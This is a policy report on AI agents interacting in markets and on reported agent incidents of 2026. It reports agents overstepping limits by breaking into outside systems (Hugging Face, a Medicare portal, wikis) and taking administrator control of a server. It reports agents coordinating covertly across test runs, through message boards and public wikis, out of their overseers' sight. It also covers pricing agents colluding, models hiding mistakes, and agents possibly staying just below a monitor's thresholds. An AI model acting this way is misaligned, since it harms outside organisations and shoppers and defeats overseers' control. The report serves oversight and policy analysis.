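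Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied two firms that choose how much of several products to make, instead of setting prices. Such firms can collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in one product and leaving the other to its rival. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had already found that language-model agents do this without being told to or communicating directly.

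Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with copies of themselves and with each other. They ran each pairing 15 times and graded the collusion from 1 (least) to 4 (most). GPT-5 Mini and Gemini scored 3.60 together, compared with 2.93 and 2.80 against their own copies, an average of about 2.87. The other mixed pairs came much closer to the average of their members' scores against their own copies. Gemini and Grok scored 3.13, compared with an average of 3.00, and Grok and GPT-5 Mini scored 2.93, compared with about 3.07. Individual runs typically differed by about one grade, so even the large gap for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini could be partly due to chance.

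Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that mixing models doesn't have a major influence on collusion in this market. Lee found the same on average across all line-ups. The two studies disagree about particular combinations, which can matter more in Lee's market because its four sellers can include one model that holds the price up and another that follows. Still, the two-firm result is a reason not to assume that agents from different companies will fail to coordinate just because their models differ.

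Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first, a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, barely changed the average grade, which fell from 3.10 to 3.02. For two copies of GPT-5 Mini, the grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The second was a separate program that monitored public market results for signs of coordination and imposed warnings, fines and temporary suspensions. The average grade fell to 1.82, and the share of runs with the most severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%. The program worked for both mixed and unmixed pairs, using only the quantities each firm produced and no model logs. However, its thresholds were fixed, and the researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just below them.

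### Markets with buying agents

The pricing experiments use a formula in place of shoppers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Microsoft, simulates a market with agents on both sides, which is closer to the coffee grinder example. Customers' agents search for a business, exchange messages with its agent, receive offers and pay. The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants and building contractors, so the researchers know which offer would suit each customer best. The leading models could come close to the best possible result when the search function worked ideally, but did much worse as the market grew.

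Every model Bansal and colleagues tested also strongly favoured the first offer it received. They reported that this gave a fast response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. Since the bias doesn't depend on mixing different models, developer C could find it by testing its own buying agent or by checking its logs for how often the agent accepts the first offer.

The effect of the buying agent's bias would still depend on whether the sellers' agents respond at different speeds. If the first seller's model answers in two seconds and the second's takes ten, C's buying agent would usually buy from the first seller, even if the second had the better grinder. Developer B might see its customer losing sales without learning that the eight-second delay was the cause.

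### How far laboratory markets resemble real ones

All of these markets are small and simple. The pricing experiments have two to five sellers, who set their prices at the same time and see every rival's price. No new competitors enter, and no manager supervises the agents. Lee used one set of instructions and only the cheapest models. He expects the ranking of the models to be out of date soon, since developers replace them every few months.

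Some of the results look like artifacts of the experimental setup. In 4 of the 20 Gemini-only runs, all four sellers settled at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition. A real shopkeeper would probably notice that hardly anyone was buying, both in these runs and in those where GPT sellers' prices drifted far above the monopoly price. Because these outcomes hurt the sellers themselves, deployers have both the sales figures to detect them and a reason to step in.

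That correction is much less likely when the sellers profit from the outcome. With two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, all four earned much more than under competition, so none would have had a reason to complain to a developer. The shoppers lost, but they would have had no competitive price to compare with. The objection that laboratory agents are unsupervised is therefore weakest for the outcomes that regulators worry about most.

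There may be better reason for doubt when a market has many sellers. Keppo and colleagues' five agents kept prices only 3% above the competitive level, and a popular coffee grinder may have dozens of sellers. But many local markets have only two or three sellers, and evidence from German petrol stations suggests that even older pricing software can raise prices outside a laboratory.

Fish and colleagues still found high prices when demand varied at random, when one seller had a better product, and when they used a newer model set to reason at length, which makes the basic finding more credible. There is far less evidence about the effects of particular mixtures of models, and most of it comes from one experiment with four cheap models over two days. Someone should repeat that experiment with different instructions and stronger models before anyone relies on the details.

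Almost all of this work concerns markets. Lee briefly describes one exception, a study by Riedl (2025) that measured coordination in groups of language models beyond what pairs of agents show. Riedl found that the wording of the instructions could change this coordination even when the agents couldn't communicate. The study supports the earlier point that comparing developers' records two at a time may not be enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of mixing agents from different developers.

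### Whether a mixture could be safer

There is a good argument that mixing models should reduce some risks. Suppose three agents decide by majority vote whether an invoice is genuine, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time. If they run on different models and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Similarly, ten thousand buying agents on several models may be less likely to rush to the same shop at once than ten thousand copies of one model.

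Different models are better when they check each other's work, but they can be worse when each must get its own part right. Suppose instead that three agents handle an invoice in sequence, each makes a mistake on 10% of invoices, and any mistake makes the payment wrong. If their mistakes are independent, 27.1% of payments go wrong. If all three fail on the same invoices, only 10% do. Lee's results on stability resemble this case, since two GPT sellers were enough to keep a market of four from settling.

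Mixing models can also defeat safeguards that work on each model separately. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research in which different agents made disclosures that were harmless individually but could be combined to reveal something prohibited.

The pricing experiments don't show that mixing models is generally good or bad for shoppers. Lee's market with all four models was among the best for shoppers, with a consumer score of 0.94, while the mixture of Gemini and Claude was about as bad for them as a monopoly. A marketplace that encouraged sellers to use different models without checking which ones could therefore get either result.

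The pricing experiments also don't measure whether models from different developers make mistakes on the same tasks, which the invoice example depends on. Bansal and colleagues found that all the models they tested in their market were biased towards the first offer, so a shopper who consulted three of them might have received the same bad advice from each.

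## Who noticed the agent incidents of 2026, and who knew the cause?

Nobody had a complete view of the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems or misused them, usually while a developer was training or testing the agents. The victims had records of what happened on their own servers, and the developers had records of which agents had acted and on what task. A researcher who runs a laboratory market, by contrast, can read every agent's history.

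A cause can stay unknown for weeks because the records are split between companies, because nobody recorded the decisive fact, or because one company recorded everything but didn't search its logs. Sharing helps most when the records are split. It can't recover a fact that nobody recorded, and a company that hasn't searched its logs has no findings to share.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | Who held the logs that explained it | When someone made the connection | When the affected party was told |
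|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | OpenAI | 20 July | 20 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Three companies breached in Anthropic's tests | Earlier in 2026 | Anthropic, in a later review | Anthropic | By 30 July | Public announcement on 30 July |
| German programming wiki | May | Outside researchers, and reportedly OpenAI some weeks before them | Probably OpenAI | Public report on 4 September | Public report on 4 September |
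| Wikimedia's sites | May, for the outage | Wikimedia, in its own investigation | Probably OpenAI | Announced on 5 October | Wikimedia worked it out itself |

In each case, investigators traced the activity to one developer's agents, and the victim was an outside organisation. These incidents therefore show that records were split between organisations, but not that interactions between agents running on different companies' models caused harm.

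### How two companies discovered that they had the same incident

*Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, is the victim's account of an intrusion at Hugging Face, which runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. The company's security software, which uses a language model to separate real alarms from noise, had flagged the intrusion. Staff recovered more than 17,000 recorded events, which let them reconstruct the timeline and identify the credentials (passwords and access keys) the intruder had touched. They could also tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model it ran on. They thought it might be a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed through prompting, or an open-weight model without safeguards.

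By then, some other AI companies had received parts of the attack log. Hugging Face first tried to analyse it with those companies' commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. In the companies' logs, the excerpts probably looked like another attempt at misuse. Hugging Face finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines, so no more of the attack log left the company.

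OpenAI had the missing information. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on an internal system. That activity had played no part in the intrusion, and at first nobody saw a connection. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after its own incident. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

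A few credentials, an account and a server name were enough to make the match, so neither company had to hand over a prompt or a customer's conversation. But OpenAI began looking only because of an alert about something else, and it knew whom to call only because the credentials belonged to Hugging Face.

If the companies had compared these details when OpenAI first wrote, they might have saved three days. That could have cut short the agents' continuing activity inside OpenAI, where they gained further access on 19 July, though it wouldn't have prevented the intrusion, which ended on 13 July.

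### Warnings that OpenAI already had

An earlier response to OpenAI's own warnings could have done much more. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on an internal server, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the server the same way. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity knocked out the server, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline and tightened the controls. Testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

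OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It writes that the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know in early July how significant the message board was, although responders had found it in June. The data was all at one company, and some of it had been examined by people who misjudged it or didn't pass on what they knew.

This case also weakens the argument that complete logs would solve the problem of interaction effects. The agents were passing notes between test runs that were supposed to be separate, so the danger came partly from what they did as a group. They all ran on OpenAI's models and machines, and OpenAI still missed what they were doing. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for customers would have caught the behaviour, but it ran these tests with reduced safeguards.

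A similar flaw appeared in an earlier case, the spying operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Will Anderson uses this case to argue that monitoring agents one at a time can miss what a group is doing. Anthropic ran the model for every task, so it didn't need another company's logs to analyse them together.

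Outsiders could have judged OpenAI's warnings differently if they had been allowed to see them in time. OpenAI later brought in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research, but their access was limited. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI set the terms of the review, which covered roughly the week of the breach and gave the researchers a few days in its offices. The warnings of May and June fell outside that week.

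### Eighty-three days in the Medicare case

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

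OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach (84 counting from 18 June, the date in America when it happened). OpenAI had the record throughout, but took up to 54 days to find the breach in it and at least 29 more to tell the agency. A strict duty to notify victims would have removed most of the delay after the discovery, but wouldn't have made OpenAI find the breach any sooner.

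OpenAI had sent its email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and almost 36 more hours passed before anyone at Services Australia saw it. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September.

Services Australia also had logs, which its staff went through to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described, so at least some record of the visit was probably there all summer. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also wanted investigators to establish why the government's systems hadn't detected the breach. Either OpenAI or the government might have noticed the breach alone. Having two records helped later, when Services Australia could check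 OpenAI's assurance that the agent hadn't read patient records, rather than take it on trust.

### What developers found when they searched old logs

After the Hugging Face case, Anthropic looked for similar breaches by its own models, according to Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free*. It searched for signs that Claude had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and found that several Claude models had broken into three companies during security tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the breaches had happened earlier in the year and had gone undetected at the time.

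Anthropic announced this nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI had published an account of what went wrong, without giving Anthropic any logs, and Anthropic then knew what to search for. This is an argument for sharing such accounts even when a developer already holds all the relevant data, though sharing them helps only with failures that someone has already noticed and described.

OpenAI's own search has been much longer. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* in late September that the company still didn't know the full extent of its agents' activity, two months after identifying the Hugging Face intruders as its own. Reuters put the material under review at about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes, in *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Nobody can read that much, so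 investigators have to decide what to search for, and they may miss a kind of behaviour that nobody has thought of.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described cases going back to the previous October, which OpenAI published along with deadlines for future disclosures. OpenAI was also notifying outside organisations in stages, starting with cases where its models might have bypassed security, impaired a service or otherwise harmed a website (*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, 2026). This order is sensible for dealing with individual victims, but less useful for finding effects made up of many small disturbances, because each disturbance would look unimportant by itself.

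### What outsiders could establish from the wikis

On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published their discovery of a message board for agents on a public wiki. Willison (2026) summarised it the same day in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that thousands of agents had used an abandoned German site to exchange answers on a timed test, and volunteers soon found other sites. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* reported more than 15,000 edits.

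Unlike most victims, the outsiders could read what the agents had written to one another, but they still had to infer whose agents they were. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI replied that it couldn't respond meaningfully to findings it hadn't reviewed, and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Only OpenAI's internal records could settle when its staff found out.

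The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that Wikimedia attributed millions of automated requests and a number of unapproved edits, nearly all on test pages, to OpenAI's agents. Wikimedia found no sign that the agents had used its systems to coordinate or had compromised any data. Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* quotes Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, expressing concern about how difficult the activity had been to investigate and attribute.

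The agents had also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a Wikimedia data service that partly failed in May. Wikimedia thinks the queries may have contributed to the outage. OpenAI is working with Wikimedia on the findings, but Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* reported that OpenAI hadn't verified this one.

Wikimedia and OpenAI could answer this question by combining their records. Suppose the service normally copes with 1,000 queries a second and failed at 1,200. If OpenAI's logs showed that its agents had sent 300 of those queries, the service would probably have survived without them, but if they had sent only 30, it would have failed anyway. Wikimedia can measure the total, but it can only estimate OpenAI's share as long as agents don't reliably identify themselves. Deckelmann wants AI companies to make their systems easy for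 website owners to recognise, which would let a website's own logs show which queries came from those systems.

### Moltbook

The wikis became meeting places for agents by accident, but Moltbook was built as a social network for them. People can connect agents built on different companies' models there, so it is a better place than the test environments to look for interactions between different developers' agents.

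Commonly cited figures give Moltbook over 1.5 million agents and about 17,000 identified human owners. If both are right, there are on average about 88 agents for each known owner, and one person could own all the agents in what looks like a lively discussion among a dozen of them. The figures don't show which model an account runs on, how many accounts are active, or whether a person wrote a particular post.

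An agent called Tom published complaints on a blog and on Moltbook after Wikipedia blocked it, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of a company called Covexent, said he might have suggested that it write about the episode. Readers couldn't tell from the posts alone whether Tom was protesting on its own initiative. They would have needed Jacobs's account, or perhaps the agent's stored instructions, to learn of his possible role.

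Tom's posts also described how a Wikipedia editor had tried text that is supposed to make Anthropic's model, Claude, refuse to continue, but it didn't work. If it had worked, outsiders would have had good evidence that Tom ran on Claude. The failure proves little, since Tom might run on another model, or its software might have removed the text before the model read it.

Researchers counted prompt injections on Moltbook, but to learn whether any agent obeyed them, they would need to know what the agent did elsewhere, perhaps in its owner's email or files. The owner may have a record of those actions, and the developer may have part of it.

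### Has anyone confirmed harm between different developers' agents?

None of the incidents described here is a confirmed case of harm caused by agents from different developers interacting. The three prominent cases that Anderson analyses as failures involving several agents are not examples either, because the agents in each case ran on one company's models.

The closest thing to an exception is a set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. In August it reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Some agents had used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs that were supposed to be separate. Anderson attributes this to copies of Mythos 5 and doesn't describe any exchange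 between the two companies' models. Because the institute ran both models, it was better placed than either developer to notice such an exchange.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that such harm is rare, because hardly anyone in these investigations was looking for it. OpenAI and Anthropic searched for misbehaviour by their own models, and Wikimedia focused on OpenAI's agents. Any of them could have come across another company's agent and recorded it as an ordinary website visitor or an unknown account.

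Most of the incidents also began in training or testing, where the agents were trying to complete a task and had no reason to deal with a rival company's agent. Two sellers' agents in a marketplace meet under quite different conditions, so the break-ins are a poor guide to how often such meetings go wrong. An estimate based on them could be too high or too low.

To confirm a case, investigators would have to establish which developers' models were involved and how one agent affected the other. They would also need some evidence that the harm wouldn't have happened without the interaction. The victim of a break-in at least has a reason to investigate, but a shopper who overpays for a coffee grinder may not have one.

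## What do AI developers share with one another now?

AI developers exchange some safety information, mostly about attacks on their models or dangerous things the models can do. They share it mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023 (a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time). Some developers also deal with each other directly, and the American government has opened or proposed several other channels.

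The coffee grinder example can test these channels. Suppose the two sellers' agents, running on models from developers A and B, push the price from $89 to $120 over eight weeks. Nobody has hacked anything, and neither agent has disobeyed its instructions. Somebody would need the times and amounts of both agents' price changes to recognise the spiral as an interaction effect. They would also need the instructions and model outputs behind those changes to explain it. The published descriptions of the channels don't discuss such a case, so the answers below are inferences from what each channel covers.

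### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum's staff had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on what they could share and what legal protection they needed. The Forum had also tried a simpler kind of sharing when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards), by helping to notify researchers at the other companies.

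The agreement covers three categories of information. The last column of the table gives a marketplace event that would probably fit each one.

| Category | What it covers | Marketplace event that would probably fit |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Ways to defeat a model's safeguards or intended function, such as jailbreaks and corrupted training data | A hidden command in a product review that buying agents obey |
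| Threats | Attempts to manipulate frontier models or gain unauthorised access to them, including who is behind an attack and how it works | A group that plants such commands on many shopping sites |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, hacking or autonomous action | A selling agent that breaks into the marketplace's servers to change a rival's price |

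The price spiral fits none of them, because nobody is attacking a model and setting the price of a coffee grinder isn't an ability that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum also describes the agreement as narrow and aimed at risks to national security and public safety, which probably excludes the spiral even if the agents were acting autonomously.

The Forum's category of threats covers attacks on frontier models, but in the Hugging Face intrusion the models were the attackers. Security teams typically exchange details like the outside account and the server name that helped to connect the two companies' records, but it isn't clear that the Forum's definition of a threat would include them. They might count instead as evidence of a capability of concern. In any case, Hugging Face, which had those details first, isn't one of the six companies.

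Companies that receive information may use it for only nine purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May, lists them as threat detection, safer model development, incident planning, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety policies, monitoring systems, and the search for flaws in a company's own systems. If A learned through the Forum how B's agents respond to a price cut, it could use the information to improve its monitoring, but not to train a pricing agent that outsells B's agents. The permitted uses would therefore allow work on price spirals, but the list of categories excludes price spirals.

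It is hard to judge what the agreement has achieved. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The May brief reports that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. But the Forum doesn't give the number of exchanges or name a flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it. Its *FMF Information Sharing* page lists only three publications on the subject, the latest being the May brief, and nobody outside the Forum appears to have published figures on how much members share or what effect it has.

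The Forum has a good reason to keep jailbreaks secret, since publishing them would help attackers. But attackers would learn very little from a yearly count of warnings and of how many led to a fix.

The Forum defends the narrow scope by arguing that clear categories bring together the teams that work on a particular risk, and that open-ended sharing gives them too many reports they can't use. This is persuasive for jailbreaks, because the company that finds one usually knows what it has found. It is less persuasive for interaction effects. Developer A's half of the price spiral looks like ordinary business until someone compares it with Developer B's half. If companies share only what they already recognise as a serious risk, most such cases will be left out before anyone can compare them.

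The agreement also leaves out many developers whose agents could be on the other side of a transaction. DeepSeek, for example, isn't among the six, so the agreement includes only one of the two developers in Lee's market of Gemini and DeepSeek sellers. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies. In May it was still working on the expansion, and no new participant seems to have joined since.

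### Where near misses belong

The May brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge, usually in several directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set threshold, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it. Hugging Face's replacement of its exposed credentials was incident response. A notice from OpenAI to a government agency would have been incident reporting, and a message to Anthropic about which signs to look for would have been information sharing.

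The Frontier Model Forum thinks near misses should mostly be handled through voluntary information sharing. It worries that a broad duty to report would flood authorities with minor events and make companies less willing to share early warnings. It also advises against automatically requiring companies to tell a regulator about any problem they share with one another, because they would then share less. The Forum's own role is limited to voluntary sharing, and it describes itself as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting" in slides with the same title as the brief, prepared for a workshop at the American standards agency NIST.

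This division is sensible, but it leaves each company to decide whether to share near misses. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI could have shared its early warnings through a voluntary channel, but only if its staff had understood how significant the warnings were.

Near misses between two companies' agents are even harder to spot. Suppose the grinder's price jumps to $120 for one afternoon, until a seller's manager notices and resets it. Developer A has a record of an odd afternoon, which hardly anyone would think worth sending to a competitor. Ten such afternoons across five developers' customers might be worth investigating.

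### The plan for a standards authority

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, who compared this with cooperation among airlines and saw no need for an antitrust exemption. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July had proposed an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had recently accused the leading American companies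 of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). As of early December, the companies don't appear to have announced a launch.

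*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, gives the most detailed account of the plan. The proposed authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how they should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The companies hadn't decided whether the authority would run its own tests, which might duplicate the work of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They didn't expect it to cover Meta or many developers of open models at first.

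The authority would write rules for reports, but the plan does not call for developers to compare their logs. The rules could still help a great deal if they required every incident report to name the platform, the time and any other agents involved, because two companies' reports about the same event would then be much easier to match. But A would file a report about the grinder only if the definition of an incident included harm that occurs when every agent works as intended.

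### OpenAI's deadlines for disclosure

OpenAI has also set itself deadlines, which Fried and Sabin describe. Any employee may flag suspected model misbehaviour for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which will generally include complex cases involving third parties, take longer. Employees who want a case disclosed can appeal to senior leaders if overruled.

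OpenAI publishes these disclosures, so every other developer can read them, including those outside the Forum. This can be valuable. Anthropic, for example, found the three break-ins by its own models after OpenAI had made the Hugging Face case public.

The deadlines are weakest for incidents at other organisations. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. A limit of 12 business days from then would have expired on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency. But OpenAI could reasonably have put the breach on the slower track, for which Fried and Sabin report no fixed limit. Harm between two developers' agents involves a third party almost by definition, so it would often go on the slower track too.

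The price spiral probably wouldn't enter the process. The cases that OpenAI disclosed in September involved models that hid mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, or uploaded files against instructions. In one case, agents working together put a workbook on a public file-hosting site so that others could fetch it, although they had been told to use only local files. By contrast, a pricing agent that follows a rival's price is doing what the seller asked, and an employee who reviewed its history would find nothing to flag.

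### Joint tests and model copying

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results that August. They tested how each model behaved by itself, for example whether it would help with misuse or flatter the user.

The same kind of cooperation could show how the two companies' agents behave together, without either company sharing customer data. Lee's experiment needed only paid access to four models. A joint test would be more useful than Lee's if each company also contributed realistic instructions from its commercial products. The test still couldn't reveal whether the sellers of a particular coffee grinder had driven up its price last month.

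Developers have a stronger commercial reason to cooperate against distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Companies that do this without permission may spread their queries over many accounts and several developers' models. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was sharing technical indicators of such campaigns with other AI developers and cloud companies. The proposed antitrust exemption for AI developers would also cover information about Chinese companies' attempts to extract data.

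Detecting accounts that work together to copy a model is technically similar to detecting pricing agents that work together, but the developer's incentives are very different. When someone copies its model, the developer is the victim, and the accounts it reports to competitors belong to people who broke its rules. When two sellers' agents raise a price together, they harm shoppers, and the developer would be reporting its own paying customers.

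### Channels that governments have opened or proposed

The most advanced American channel is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI systems discover. President Trump ordered its creation in June 2026, and it had begun taking in vulnerabilities by July, when the White House published *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily. The agencies that run it check reported flaws, remove duplicates and help get the most urgent fixes out first. The law firm Wiley stresses in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that companies should still report active incidents through other channels.

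Gold Eagle might help if a flaw in the marketplace's software let one seller's agent alter another's listing. It would not help with the price spiral, which involves no flaw to repair. Gold Eagle also depends partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some liability when they exchange threat information. Wiley gave the law's expiry date as 30 September, but in November CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that it would expire in December.

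The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security. The center would share information about AI-related security threats to critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies. It would have little reason to collect ordinary commercial data, such as the prices of kitchen equipment.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, could have a wider scope. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining tests of frontier models before deployment with a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents. Whether the system could take a report about the grinder would depend on how it defined an incident. In mid-September, Claims Journal called the chances of any AI proposal passing by the end of the year slim. The House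 of Representatives has passed a defence bill with an AI incident and vulnerability programme, but that programme would serve the Pentagon.

The administration has pressed developers to report incidents without waiting for a new law. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told them to do so in October. By November the task force was also offering incentives, with officials urging agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would come forward, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Egypt's Shorouk News in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. CNA adds that the task force's vice chair, Emil Michael, spoke of progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing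 cybersecurity information. Those standards could become an important channel for sharing information, but the discussion so far has been about cyberattacks and agents that escape their limits.

Six large technology companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, officials and the companies set deadlines for each company to have an internal monitoring team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for its controls by the end of January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). These steps might have helped with OpenAI's unread warnings, but none of them requires one company to send information to another.

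By November, ten AI companies and six governments had backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere had signed, but Google and Meta had not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Among other things, the companies promised early warnings "to prevent cascading systemic risks". That wording comes closer to describing interaction effects than anything in the Forum's agreement. It is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the promise.

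### Would any channel carry the two sellers' records?

The table applies the test to each channel. The answers are inferences from each channel's published scope, and those for bodies that don't exist yet are little more than guesses.

| Channel | Would the price spiral be in scope? | Would the data needed to recognise it be sent? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Almost certainly not | No. Members share flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities |
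| OpenAI's disclosures | Only if staff judged the pricing to be misbehaviour | At most OpenAI's side of the event |
| Planned standards authority | Depends on its definition of an incident | Probably reports, not logs |
| Joint evaluations | Yes, if the developers chose to simulate a market | Test data only |
| Exchanges about model copying | No | No. They concern accounts that copy models |
| Proposed AI information-sharing centre | No | No |
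| Gold Eagle | No | No. It handles software flaws |
| Warner's voluntary reporting system | Depends on its definition of an incident | Probably one company's report at a time |
| Standards under discussion at the task force | Probably not | Probably not |
| Paris call | Only if the effect were large enough to count as systemic | Unclear |

Blaming the Forum for this would be unfair. A coffee grinder that costs $31 too much isn't a catastrophe, and governments already have competition authorities to deal with high prices. Those authorities can demand documents, which no voluntary channel can do. If prices were the only concern, there would be a good case for leaving them to the authorities and the marketplaces.

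But the same scope rules would apply to effects that no competition authority looks for. If thousands of buying agents running on several models all switched shops at once, no one would have attacked or misused a model. The Forum's categories would therefore exclude the event, as they exclude the price spiral, unless the result was so damaging that members treated it as a capability of concern. By then, sharing information would help explain the damage but would come too late to warn anyone.

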